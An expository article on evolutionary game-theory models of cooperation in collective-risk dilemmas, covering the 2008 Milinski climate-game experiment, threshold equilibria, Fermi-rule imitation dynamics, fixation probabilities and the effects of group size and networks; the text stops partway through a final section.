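# Evolutionary models of cooperation in collective-risk games

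## The collective-risk dilemma and the experiment that started the models

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which the members of a group must together pay a target sum by a deadline, and each may lose the money they kept if the group falls short. Climate change is the usual example. Countries share the cost of preventing a disaster, each would like the others to pay more, and if together they do too little, the disaster may hit everyone. In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues turned this situation into a laboratory game. Later, Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco, Arne Traulsen and their co-authors built mathematical models of the game in which people copy whoever is doing better instead of working out the best move. These models are evolutionary, although they mostly describe the evolution of habits, not genes.

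### Public goods, free riding and thresholds

The game derives from the public goods game, a standard tool of experimental economics. *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games* describes a typical version. Four people each receive 20 units of money and privately decide how many to put into a group project, keeping the rest. The experimenter doubles the total contributed and divides it equally among the four. Each unit contributed therefore produces 2 units for the group but returns only half a unit to the contributor, who could have kept the full unit.

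If all four give everything, each ends up with 40. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. But if one person gives nothing while the other three give everything, that person ends up with 50 and the three givers with 30 each. Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys the common benefit without contributing to it. In this version of the game, free riding is a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player the most whatever the others do.

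Benefits here grow in proportion to contributions, but many real projects do not work like that. A half-built dyke, for example, keeps out no water. In a threshold public goods game, the benefit arrives only if contributions reach a set level. Marks, Lehr and Brastow (2003), in *Cooperation Versus Free-Riding in a Threshold Public Goods Setting*, point out that a threshold removes the dominant strategy to free ride but not the temptation. A player may do better by contributing if their money would bring the group up to the threshold, but does better by keeping it if it would make no difference. The best move therefore depends on what the others will do, which each player has to guess.

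The collective-risk dilemma keeps the threshold, but players contribute to prevent a collective loss. They start with money, and if they reach the target, they keep what is left of it. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* contrasts this with the usual game, in which players contribute to create a collective benefit.

### The rules and the payoffs

The general form has N players, each with an endowment E, who play for R rounds. In every round each player decides how much to put into a common pool, and Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, cap the amount at E/R per round, so that someone who always pays the maximum has nothing left at the end. The target is T. The risk r is the probability that members lose their remaining money if the group misses the target. A player who has paid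 in g altogether can expect

- E − g, if the group's contributions add up to T or more;
- (1 − r)(E − g), if they add up to less.

Players get no refunds, even for money paid into a pool that falls short of the target or has already reached it.

It also follows that, within a group, a person who paid less always ends up with more than a person who paid more, or with the same amount if everyone loses everything. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), who had language models play the same game, state this as a small theorem in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Two members face the same pool and the same risk, so their expected payoffs can differ only through what each of them paid. This holds whether the group succeeds or fails, and it matters a good deal once players start to copy one another.

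### The 2008 experiment

Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, ran the game with thirty groups of six students. Each student had 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, players could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a "climate account" after seeing what every member had given in the previous round. The target was 120 euros, half of the group's combined 240. The fair share, an equal division of the target, was 20 euros each, which a player could pay by giving 2 euros every round.

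Groups that reached 120 euros kept the money they had not contributed. Groups that missed it lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent. Ten groups played at each risk level. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment that repeated the 90 per cent condition as its baseline, the collected money was to pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Players who cared about this cause had a reason to contribute that the payoff rule leaves out.

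| Risk | Groups that reached 120 euros | Mean sum collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | about 118 euros |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | about 92 euros |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | about 73 euros |

People contributed more when the risk of loss was higher, but only half the groups reached the target even when failure meant near-certain loss of their remaining money. With ten groups per condition, the success rates are imprecise. Five out of ten is compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 81 per cent, and the difference between five successes in one condition and one in another could plausibly be due to chance (an exact test gives a probability of about 0.14). The sums collected rise more steadily with risk than the success counts do.

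The groups that failed at 90 per cent risk missed the target narrowly. If the five successful groups had all stopped at exactly 120 euros, a mean of 118 would put the five others at about 116 on average, which is two missing 2-euro payments out of sixty decisions. The true gap would be somewhat wider if some successful groups overshot, but Milinski and colleagues describe the other groups as failing only marginally. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls a near miss the worst possible result. This holds among groups that fall short, because members of a group that nearly succeeds have paid almost the full amount without reducing their risk. At 116 euros and 90 per cent risk, the average member can expect to take home about 2 euros, compared with 4 if the whole group had paid nothing.

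At the lower risks, the groups fell far short of the target. At 10 per cent risk they gave a mean of 73 euros, or about 12 euros per player. A player in a failing group could expect to keep about 25 euros after giving that much, compared with 36 after giving nothing. Something other than expected payoff motivated these students, perhaps the advertisement, a sense of decency, or the hope that the others would contribute too.

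Hilbe and colleagues recount that players in the high-risk groups also showed a significant tendency to delay contributions until the second half of the game. They offer two possible explanations. Players who wait may be free riding, leaving the others to fill the pool, or they may be afraid of wasting money on a group that is going to fail anyway and hold back until they see what the others do. Both motives produce the same record of payments, so we cannot tell them apart from the totals by round.

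### What giving nothing and giving the fair share are worth

The three risks were well chosen because they cover the cases in which a group does better, equally well and worse if everyone pays the fair share than if nobody pays. If nobody pays, each member keeps 40 euros with probability 1 − r, so the expected payoff is 4 euros at 90 per cent risk, 20 euros at 50 per cent and 36 euros at 10 per cent. If everyone pays the fair share, each member keeps 20 euros for certain at any risk. The danger in paying the fair share is that the others may not, which leaves the payer with an expected payoff of (1 − r) × 20 euros.

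| Risk | Gives nothing, group fails | Gives 20 euros, group succeeds | Gives 20 euros, group fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 | 18 |

At 90 per cent risk, giving the fair share has five times the expected payoff of giving nothing, provided that the others pay their share too. At 10 per cent, the group does better on average if nobody gives anything. At 50 per cent, the two strategies have the same expected payoff. In general, their payoffs are equal when the risk is T/(NE), the target as a fraction of the group's total starting money.

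Whether paying a fair share is worthwhile depends on how likely the others are to do their part. Suppose that the five others will either pay exactly 100 euros between them, so that one more fair share completes the target, or fall too far short for the player to make up the difference. At 90 per cent risk, paying 20 euros has a higher expected payoff than paying nothing if the chance of completing the target is above one in nine. At 50 per cent risk, the player would have to be certain of the others just to break even. This helps to explain why the 50 per cent groups did so badly at a risk where success and total inaction have the same expected payoff.

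These calculations treat a certain 20 euros and an even chance of 40 as equally good, which most people do not. When the risk of loss is 50 per cent, any dislike of gambling makes the fair share the better choice. At 10 per cent it takes a strong dislike. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.85, where 0 means indifference to risk. Even a cautious player, though, gets the certain 20 euros only if the other five players pay enough.

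### The equilibria

Game theorists usually predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines this as a set of strategies, one per player, that are best responses to each other, so that no player has an incentive to change strategy if the others keep theirs. The definition does not require the outcome to be good for the group.

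Everyone giving nothing is such an equilibrium at every level of risk. If the five others pay nothing, a single player can add at most 40 euros, far below the 120-euro target. The group fails regardless, so each euro the player pays only reduces what they might keep. No player therefore gains by contributing alone, even at 90 per cent risk, where all six would be much better off if they reached the target together.

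The others come from going through the cases, as Huynh and colleagues do for this exact game with r below 1.

If the group misses the target, any member who paid something would have done better to pay nothing, since the group would have missed it anyway. The only equilibrium short of the target is therefore the one where everybody pays zero. Overshooting is not an equilibrium either, because payments come in steps of 2 euros. A group that overshoots has at least 122 euros in the pool, so someone could take back 2 euros and the group would still reach the target.

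That leaves groups that hit the target exactly. Paying more is pointless. Paying less sinks the group, and a player who is going to sink the group may as well pay nothing and expect (1 − r)E. Staying in is worth E − g. The player stays as long as E − g is at least (1 − r)E, which rearranges to

g ≤ rE.

Any split of contributions that adds up to exactly T is a Nash equilibrium if no player contributes more than the loss they would expect if the group failed. Hilbe and colleagues reach the same condition for the general game and note that it holds even when the costs are shared unfairly.

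At a 10 per cent risk the ceiling is 4 euros a head, so six people who stay within it can raise at most 24 of the 120 euros needed, and giving nothing is the only equilibrium. At 50 per cent the ceiling is 20 euros, and only an equal split reaches 120 without anyone exceeding it. At 90 per cent the ceiling is 36 euros, and six people can divide 120 euros in steps of 2 in 1,245,194 ways without anyone exceeding it, counting who pays what. For example, four members may pay 30 euros each while two pay nothing. The four keep 10 euros each and the two keep 40, but none of the four can gain by refusing to pay, because refusing would leave them with an expected 4 euros.

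This argument treats each player as choosing one total, whereas the students chose round by round and could react to each other. Huynh and colleagues prove that playing over ten rounds does not change which totals players can reach in an equilibrium, provided they do not randomise. They leave open whether all of these totals would survive a stricter test, in which every player's plan must remain the best one after any possible history of play. The exception is a risk of exactly 100 per cent. A failed group then has nothing, whatever its members paid, so no one can gain or lose by changing their payment unless the change rescues the group, and many ways of failing become equilibria too.

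### Which equilibrium a population reaches

This theory does not fit the experiment very well. Twenty-four of the thirty groups missed the target, typically after contributing a good deal of money, which is not an equilibrium at any of the three risks. At 90 per cent, where the theory allows success, it allows so many ways of succeeding, as well as total failure, that it hardly predicts anything.

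Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, separates two such complaints, one about whether people play an equilibrium at all and the other about which one they play if they do. His example is a team whose output depends on its laziest member. Everyone working hard is an equilibrium, and so is everyone slacking. A worker who expects effort can easily be on a team with one who expects none. Both then act sensibly on their expectations, but the result is not an equilibrium. Nash equilibrium assumes that players' expectations about each other are correct without explaining why they would be.

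Players might form correct expectations by talking first, because one way to play is obvious to all (contributing 2 euros a round is a plausible candidate here), or by learning. Mailath thinks learning is the best available justification, and evolutionary game theory makes it explicit. In its models, players from a population meet repeatedly, and successful behaviour becomes more common, partly because people imitate it. Nobody needs to reason about what the others are thinking. Mailath reads the results as showing that such populations eventually reach an equilibrium in a range of settings. The students in the 2008 experiment played only one game each, so they could not learn from one game to the next.

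A model of this kind also gives an answer to the second complaint, because it specifies where a population starts and the rule by which it changes, which together lead to an outcome. The answer depends on the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that early hopes of using evolutionary models to choose between equilibria ran into a similar difficulty, because there were several rival definitions of evolutionary stability. It also cautions that strategies no rational player would use survive in some evolutionary models. Hilbe and colleagues choose an evolutionary model for the collective-risk dilemma because it does not presume that players are fully rational or believe each other to be.

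The outcome of the collective-risk dilemma is hard to predict because imitation can either undermine or support cooperation. Within a group, the members who contribute least keep the most money, and copying them shrinks the pool. Across groups, at 90 per cent risk, players who contribute their fair share keep 20 euros if their group reaches the target, while players who give nothing in a group that fails keep an expected 4 euros. Which comparison has more influence, and from what starting point, depends on the risk, the sizes of the group and the population, and how strongly differences in money affect whom people copy.

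## How copying is modelled

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, model copying in a collective-risk dilemma with two strategies. In a population of Z people, k cooperate and the rest defect. Groups of N people form at random and play one round. Everyone starts with an endowment b, of which cooperators pay a fraction c and defectors pay nothing. A group escapes the risk if it contains at least M cooperators.

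A defector can expect b if the group succeeds and (1 − r)b if it fails. A cooperator gets cb less in either case. In a failed group, this leaves the cooperator with slightly less than the laboratory rule would, which gives an expected payoff of (1 − r)(b − cb). With a risk of 90 per cent and c = 0.1, a cooperator in a failed group can expect nothing in the model and 0.09b under the laboratory rule.

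### Average payoffs

The model measures success by the average payoff over all the groups a person might land in. A cooperator's N − 1 companions come from the other Z − 1 people, of whom k − 1 cooperate. For a defector, k of the other Z − 1 cooperate. Nobody can fill two places in one group, so this is sampling without replacement. If m of the others cooperate, the chance that exactly j of the companions do is

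P(j | m) = (m choose j) × (Z − 1 − m choose N − 1 − j) / (Z − 1 choose N − 1).

Writing Π(j) for the payoff in a group with j cooperators, and summing over j from 0 to N − 1, the averages are

f_C(k) = Σ P(j | k − 1) Π_C(j + 1) and f_D(k) = Σ P(j | k) Π_D(j).

*Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (2014) uses the same sums for a related game.

Suppose half the population cooperates under Santos and Pacheco's settings of Z = 50, N = 6, M = 3, c = 0.1 and b = 1, with a risk of 90 per cent. A cooperator's group succeeds if it includes at least two other cooperators, which happens 81 per cent of the time. A defector's group needs at least three, which happens 52 per cent of the time. The average payoff is 0.73 for cooperators and 0.57 for defectors. Defectors earn more than cooperators within any one group, but cooperators earn more on average because they are more often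 in groups that succeed.

In an infinitely large population, the gap would be 0.18 instead of 0.16. It is smaller in a finite population because a cooperator has one fewer potential cooperating companion than a defector.

### The Fermi rule

At each step, one randomly chosen person compares their average payoff with that of another random person, and copies that person's strategy with probability

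p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_other − f_own))).

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, call this pairwise comparison. The formula is the Fermi function from statistical physics, with β as the selection intensity instead of the inverse temperature. The probability of copying, p, is one half when payoffs are equal and never quite reaches 0 or 1, so people sometimes copy somebody who is doing worse.

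| β | Chance of copying someone who earns 0.1 more | Chance of copying someone who earns 0.5 more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

The value of β means little without the units of the payoffs. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying all payoffs has the same effect as changing β. Santos and Pacheco set β to 5, with an endowment b of 1. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, set it to 0.003, but their players start with 40 units. With payoffs measured in endowments, their β is 0.12, about forty times weaker than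 Santos and Pacheco's. In their model, the probability that a player copies someone earning 16 units more is only 51.2 per cent. Sixteen units is the gap between a player who pays the fair share in a group that succeeds and one who pays nothing in a group that fails.

### Gaining and losing a cooperator

The number of cooperators rises by one when the person reconsidering is a defector, which has probability (Z − k)/Z, the person they look at is a cooperator, which has probability k/Z, and copying follows. Multiplying the three probabilities gives T+, and the same reasoning for a cooperator who looks at a defector gives T−:

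T+(k) = (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_C − f_D)))

T−(k) = (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) × 1 / (1 + exp(+β(f_C − f_D))).

With 25 cooperators in the example and β = 5, T+ is 0.173 and T− is 0.077. Three in four steps change nothing, because the two people already have the same strategy or because the person reconsidering decides not to copy.

The gradient of selection, G, is T+ minus T−. The difference between the two Fermi terms simplifies to a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero:

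G(k) = (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/Z) × tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2).

G is positive whenever cooperators earn more on average. It shrinks towards zero when either strategy is rare, since few encounters then involve two different strategies. In the example, G is 0.097 with 25 cooperators. With only 5 cooperators, groups seldom reach the threshold, defectors earn 0.062 more, and G is −0.014. Even then, about 42 per cent of changes in the population add a cooperator.

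Some papers let either member of the pair switch. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that this doubles T+ and T− and halves the time the process takes. The ratio of T+ to T− stays the same.

### Large populations and the replicator equation

Older evolutionary game theory worked with infinitely large populations and the replicator equation. For two strategies, with x as the share of cooperators, the equation is

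dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Deriving this equation from the copying process starts by counting Z steps as one unit of time. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco show that for large Z the share of cooperators then changes at a rate of x(1 − x) tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2), plus random noise of size √(x(1 − x)/Z). With 50 people, half of them cooperating, the noise is about 7 percentage points per unit of time, while selection changes the share by about 10. With 10,000 people the noise is half a point, and it vanishes as Z goes to infinity.

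If β is also small, tanh(y) is close to y, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation multiplied by β/2, which only changes the speed. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) stresses that the Fermi process does not lead to the replicator equation when selection is stronger. This makes little difference with two strategies, because tanh has the same sign as the payoff difference, so each strategy's share still rises, falls and rests at the same values. With three or more strategies, the two equations can give different paths.

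### Taking over the whole population

Without mutation, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so a finite population sooner or later becomes all cooperators or all defectors. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the odds step by step. Let φ(k) be the probability of ending with all cooperators, starting from k of them. After one step there are k + 1, k − 1 or still k cooperators, so

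φ(k) = T+(k) φ(k + 1) + T−(k) φ(k − 1) + (1 − T+(k) − T−(k)) φ(k).

Rearranging gives

φ(k + 1) − φ(k) = [T−(k)/T+(k)] × [φ(k) − φ(k − 1)].

Each increase in φ is the previous increase multiplied by a ratio. All the increases together must add up to 1, because φ(0) = 0 and φ(Z) = 1. That fixes the first one, which is the fixation probability of a single cooperator:

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + Σ_m Π_k T−(k)/T+(k)),

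where the product runs over k from 1 to m and the sum over m from 1 to Z − 1. Under the Fermi rule, T−/T+ is simply exp(−β(f_C − f_D)), so the products turn into sums of payoff differences. When β is zero every ratio is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/Z. This is the usual benchmark. Selection favours a newcomer's takeover if its probability is above 1/Z.

In the example, a lone cooperator among 49 defectors takes over with a probability of about 1.1 per cent. This is below the 2 per cent benchmark, so selection works against it. Cooperators earn less than defectors until there are eight of them, so cooperation has to spread that far by chance. A lone defector among 49 cooperators is far less likely to take over, with a probability of about 2 in a million.

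The ratio of these two probabilities, cooperator's over defector's, is exp(βS), where S is the sum of f_C − f_D over all 49 mixed populations. With b = 1, this game has

S = r(Z/N − 1) − c(Z − 1),

whatever the threshold M, because over all possible populations each number of cooperating companions is equally likely. Here S is 1.7 and the ratio is about 4,900. For large populations, S is positive when r/c is greater than the group size N.

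Small payoff differences also add up over many steps. Suppose one strategy always earned 16 units more than another in a population of 50, with the β of 0.003 that Fernández Domingos and colleagues use. A newcomer with the better strategy would have about a 5.2 per cent chance of taking over, and a newcomer with the worse one about a 0.5 per cent chance, although each act of copying is nearly a coin toss. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, therefore call selection weak when β times the population size is far below 1 and strong when it is far above 1.

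A fixation probability can mislead because it leaves out how long the takeover lasts. In the example, defectors earn more again once there are 35 or more cooperators, so the population tends to hover around a mixture. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak studied a two-person game with the same feature, the snowdrift game, in a population of 20. Fixation took on the order of a billion steps with β = 1 and 10^42 steps with β = 3. Even at β = 0.05, the times varied so widely that the average was a poor predictor of any single run.

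### Mutation

People also try things they have not seen others do. Santos and Pacheco let a person switch strategy without copying, with probability μ:

T+ with mutation = (1 − μ) T+(k) + μ(Z − k)/Z

T− with mutation = (1 − μ) T−(k) + μk/Z.

In this formula, a mutant always switches to the other strategy. In other models, it picks at random from all the strategies, including its current one. Either way, a uniform population is no longer permanent, so it is natural to calculate the share of time the population spends in each state. This is much easier if mutations are so rare that each new strategy has spread to everyone or vanished before the next appears.

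Mutation adds μ(1 − 2k/Z) to the gradient, which pushes the population towards an even mix of cooperators and defectors. Santos and Pacheco use μ = 0.01. Even this small rate matters when one strategy is rare, because copying then changes the population slowly. With 5 cooperators in the example, mutation changes G from −0.014 to −0.006, cancelling more than half of the pull towards defection.

### Redrawing a whole generation

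The simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* use the Wright-Fisher process, a classic model from population genetics. Everyone plays many games and gets an average payoff. The computer then draws a complete new population, choosing each member's parent with a probability proportional to the parent's fitness and copying that parent's strategy. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) applies the process to another game. It defines fitness as exp(β × payoff) and describes the draw as sampling with replacement, so one successful player can have many successors. Hindersin and colleagues explain that the exponential keeps fitness positive even when payoffs are negative, which allows any value of β.

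The number of cooperators can change a lot in one generation. In the example with 25 cooperators out of 50, the next generation is expected to have about 35, give or take 3. Fifty steps of pairwise comparison, which give each person one chance on average to reconsider, would add about five cooperators. Because the number can jump by any amount, the derivation from T+ and T− no longer applies, and Traulsen and Hauert note that there is no exact formula for the fixation probabilities. Under weak selection, the process behaves much like those that change one person at a time.

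Mutation is also finer-grained in these simulations, because each number in a strategy can change separately. A strategy consists of a threshold for each round and the amounts to contribute when the pool is above or below it. A random error shifts a threshold slightly or replaces one contribution. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, a later study with the same approach, simulates 100 people playing 1,000 two-person games per generation, or 20 each on average. Mutation has a probability of 0.03 and shifts thresholds by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.15.

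### What copying leaves out

The models assume that people know average payoffs. According to *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, the usual justification is that people play many games between changes of strategy. In a single game like that of 2008, a player who gave nothing in a failed group might keep 40 euros by luck, but averaging over many games removes that luck. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak suggest that lowering β can partly account for this luck, because judging others by noisy payoffs has a similar effect.

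In models of copying, players do not learn from their own experience. A player who did badly after contributing can change strategy only by copying someone with a different one or by mutating. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* instead uses introspection dynamics, in which players revise their own strategy without imitating anyone. It argues that imitation is less plausible when one player's best strategy would not work well for another, for instance because they play with different partners.

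Players also don't look ahead, so nobody considers whether their own payment would bring the group to the threshold. Traulsen and Hauert point out that a player who worked out the best reply could adopt a strategy that nobody in the population uses, but a copier cannot. Santos and Pacheco defend copying on the grounds that policies change over time and respond to what others do and achieve, though they concede that countries negotiating over climate will usually be better informed than the players in their model.

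Strategies can still include some judgement. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) includes players who pay a cost to find out how high the risk is and cooperate only if it exceeds their tolerance. Whether such players become common still depends on imitation, and the paper calculates their chances using fixation probabilities.

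## When cooperation can survive in the one-shot game

In a very large population, a short formula is enough to compare cooperators with defectors. Santos and Pacheco use it to work out when cooperation can last and how common it must become before it spreads on its own.

### The pivotal contributor

Suppose a player's N − 1 companions have already made their choices.

- If at most M − 2 of them cooperate, the group fails whatever the player does. Contributing costs cb and brings nothing.
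- If M or more cooperate, the group succeeds without the player. Contributing again costs cb and brings nothing.
- If exactly M − 1 cooperate, the player's contribution rescues the group. It raises what the player can expect from (1 − r)b to b, a gain of rb, at a cost of cb.

A contribution therefore pays only when the player is pivotal, meaning that the group succeeds with the contribution and fails without it. If a share x of a large population cooperates, each companion is a cooperator with probability x, and the chance of having exactly M − 1 cooperating companions is

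Γ(x) = (N − 1 choose M − 1) × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(N−M).

The player pays the cost for certain and gets the benefit with probability Γ(x), so on average

f_C − f_D = b(rΓ(x) − c).

Cooperators earn more than defectors whenever Γ(x) is greater than c/r, the ratio of cost to risk.

In the one-shot game, a pivotal player does better by contributing whenever r is greater than c, because the group fails if that player defects. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players would defect, because defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group. That comparison is correct, but their conclusion does not follow, because a pivotal player's choice changes whether the group succeeds.

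Economists had found the same condition long before. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analyse a threshold game that Palfrey and Rosenthal introduced in 1984, in which every player contributes with the same probability. In equilibrium, the chance of being pivotal must equal the cost divided by the benefit, which is Γ = c/r here. The evolutionary model adds a direction of change, which makes it possible to tell stable equilibria from unstable ones. Tavoni (2014), in *Evolutionary escape from the climate dilemma*, considers this a significant advantage of the approach.

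### Two mixed equilibria or none

When 1 < M < N, Γ is zero if nobody cooperates and zero if everybody does. In between it has a single peak. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (M − 1)/x = (N − M)/(1 − x), so the peak is at

x = (M − 1)/(N − 1).

At the peak of Γ, the average number of cooperating companions, (N − 1)x, is M − 1. If c/r is above the peak, defectors always earn more and cooperation dies out. If c/r is below it, Γ equals c/r at two values of x, the coordination barrier xL and the higher coexistence point xR. Below xL, cooperators are too rare to complete many groups, and their share shrinks. Between xL and xR, their share grows. Above xR, most groups have more contributors than they need, and the share shrinks again.

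With N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1, Γ(x) is 10x²(1 − x)³. Its maximum is 0.3456, at x = 0.4, so cooperation can survive only if the risk is above 0.1/0.3456, or about 29 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the barrier is at about 20 per cent cooperators and the coexistence point at about 63 per cent. When loss is certain, they are at about 12 and 74 per cent. Higher risk therefore lowers the barrier and raises the share of cooperators at the coexistence point.

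These figures are for an infinite population, but they are close to those for a population of 50. At 90 per cent risk, the formula gives crossings at 13 and 72 per cent, compared with 16 and 70 per cent (8 and 35 cooperators) in the population of 50.

Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, give a quicker way to count the equilibria. Their method lists a player's gain from contributing when 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 of the other players cooperate. The number of mixed equilibria is either equal to the number of sign changes in this list or smaller by an even number. For N = 6 and M = 3, the signs are minus, minus, plus, minus, minus, minus. The sign changes twice, so there are either two mixed equilibria or none, except at the exact boundary between these cases, where the two merge into one unstable equilibrium.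 The rule depends only on the signs, so it also works when the cost of contributing varies with the number of other cooperators.

The models so far treat the risk as fixed, but a real danger may grow or shrink with what people do about it. *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* (2023) lets risk and cooperation influence each other. In one version, cooperation can last only if the risk has risen to its maximum and, as before, the peak of Γ is high enough. Even then, the population may end up with no cooperators, depending on where it started. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets the cost change as well and also finds that the starting point can determine whether the population ends up with only defectors or a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

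### How many contributors a group needs

Santos and Pacheco find that raising the threshold M increases the share of cooperators at the coexistence point but makes that point harder to reach. The formula gives these values for groups of six with c = 0.1 and a risk of 90 per cent:

| Contributors needed (M) | Lowest risk at which cooperation can survive | Barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed there |
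| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | none | 36% | 93% |
| 2 | 24% | 2% | 55% | 93% |
| 3 | 29% | 13% | 72% | 95% |
| 4 | 29% | 28% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 24% | 45% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 | 10% | 64% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, one contributor is enough, so a lone cooperator among defectors is always pivotal and cooperation faces no barrier. Universal cooperation is stable in the last row because all six must contribute, which leaves defectors no successful groups to exploit.

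Once cooperation is established, groups succeed slightly more often when the threshold is higher. At a threshold of M = 2, the average group contains 3.3 cooperators and 93 per cent of groups succeed. But with a higher threshold, cooperation needs a larger initial share of cooperators to survive. If a quarter of the population cooperates, cooperation will persist when groups need three contributors but die out when they need four.

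### Larger groups

Santos and Pacheco vary the group size N from 4 to 48 in a population of 50, first with a fixed threshold of two contributors and then with a threshold of half the group. In both cases they conclude that larger groups inhibit cooperation.

The formula for an infinite population helps to separate what is going on. With c/r = 0.1:

| Group size N | Barrier (M = 2) | Coexistence (M = 2) | Groups that succeed (M = 2) | Barrier (M = N/2) | Coexistence (M = N/2) | Groups that succeed (M = N/2) |
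| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 97% | 4% | 80% | 97% |
| 8 | 2% | 43% | 92% | 19% | 70% | 94% |
| 12 | 1% | 29% | 91% | 27% | 65% | 91% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 15% | 89% | 38% | 58% | 85% |
| 48 | 0.2% | 7% | 88% | 45% | 53% | 71% |

With a fixed threshold of two cooperators, the share of cooperators falls from 80 to 7 per cent as group size grows from 4 to 48. But the average number of cooperators in a group rises from 3.2 to 3.6, and groups succeed almost as often as before. The share of cooperators is therefore a poor measure of success here.

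Nöldeke and Peña prove the general result for a fixed threshold. In the best equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, members of larger groups are less likely to contribute and have lower expected payoffs, and the group is less likely to succeed. The chance of success need not fall to zero, though, and in this example it levels off at about 87 per cent as the group grows.

Larger groups also have an advantage when the threshold is fixed. Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, show that the coexistence point and the barrier both fall as groups grow, as long as both still exist. The lower barrier makes cooperation easier to start, although the lower coexistence point means a smaller share of the population cooperates once cooperation is established.

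With a threshold proportional to group size, this advantage disappears. As groups grow, the barrier rises and the coexistence point falls until the two meet. The peak of Γ also shrinks, because one person's contribution rarely decides the outcome in a large group. With c = 0.1 and a threshold of half the group, groups of four can sustain cooperation at any risk above 23 per cent, while groups of 48 need at least 86 per cent. In groups of more than 64, cooperation cannot survive even when failure means certain loss.

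Cooperation in large groups is even harder to sustain when the population is finite. In a population of 50, a group of 48 contains nearly everybody, so cooperators and defectors almost always succeed or fail together. For cooperators to earn more, their groups must succeed more often than the defectors' groups by at least c/r, or 10 percentage points. In groups of 48, the difference never exceeds 4 points with M = 2, or about 2 points with M = 24, so defectors earn more in every mixed population. If the group is the whole population, everybody always succeeds or fails together, and defectors earn exactly cb more whatever the risk.

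This last result depends on the assumption that people copy whoever is doing better. When the whole population forms one group, a pivotal contributor who quits makes the group fail, and ends up worse off if r is greater than c. But people who copy do not consider this. They see that defectors have more money and follow them. The model therefore predicts that the group will fail even when each contributor would be worse off by quitting.

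### Overlapping groups of different sizes

Countries belong to different numbers of alliances, and alliances vary in size. Santos and Pacheco represent this with a network of 500 people. Each person is at the centre of one group, made up of that person and their direct neighbours, and also belongs to each neighbour's group. Someone with five neighbours therefore plays six games, and the payoffs add up. The network is scale-free, meaning most people have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. The average group has seven members and the smallest has four.

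At high risk with M = 3 in every group, the coexistence point is substantially higher than in a population where groups form at random, and the barrier is slightly lower. Santos and Pacheco attribute this to the hubs, the players at the centre of large groups. A large group reaches three contributors easily, so its central player does well. When that player cooperates, the neighbours copy, and cooperation spreads to small groups, where the threshold is harder to reach. The gain is smaller when the threshold grows in proportion to group size, because large groups then lose their advantage. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) report in their review, *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, that the gain vanishes when risk is low.

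There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, payoffs add up over games, so hubs are attractive to copy partly because they play more games. A model that averaged payoffs could give hubs less influence. Second, the calculation places cooperators on the network at random, 20,000 times for each of the points it averages, and records which way the next step would go. After many rounds of copying, cooperators would not be scattered at random, since people resemble the neighbours they copied.

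### Does the cost disappear when everything is lost?

Under the published formula, a cooperator in a failed group still pays the full cost cb, so its payoff is negative when the risk is 100 per cent. Pacheco and colleagues use the same formula in their review.

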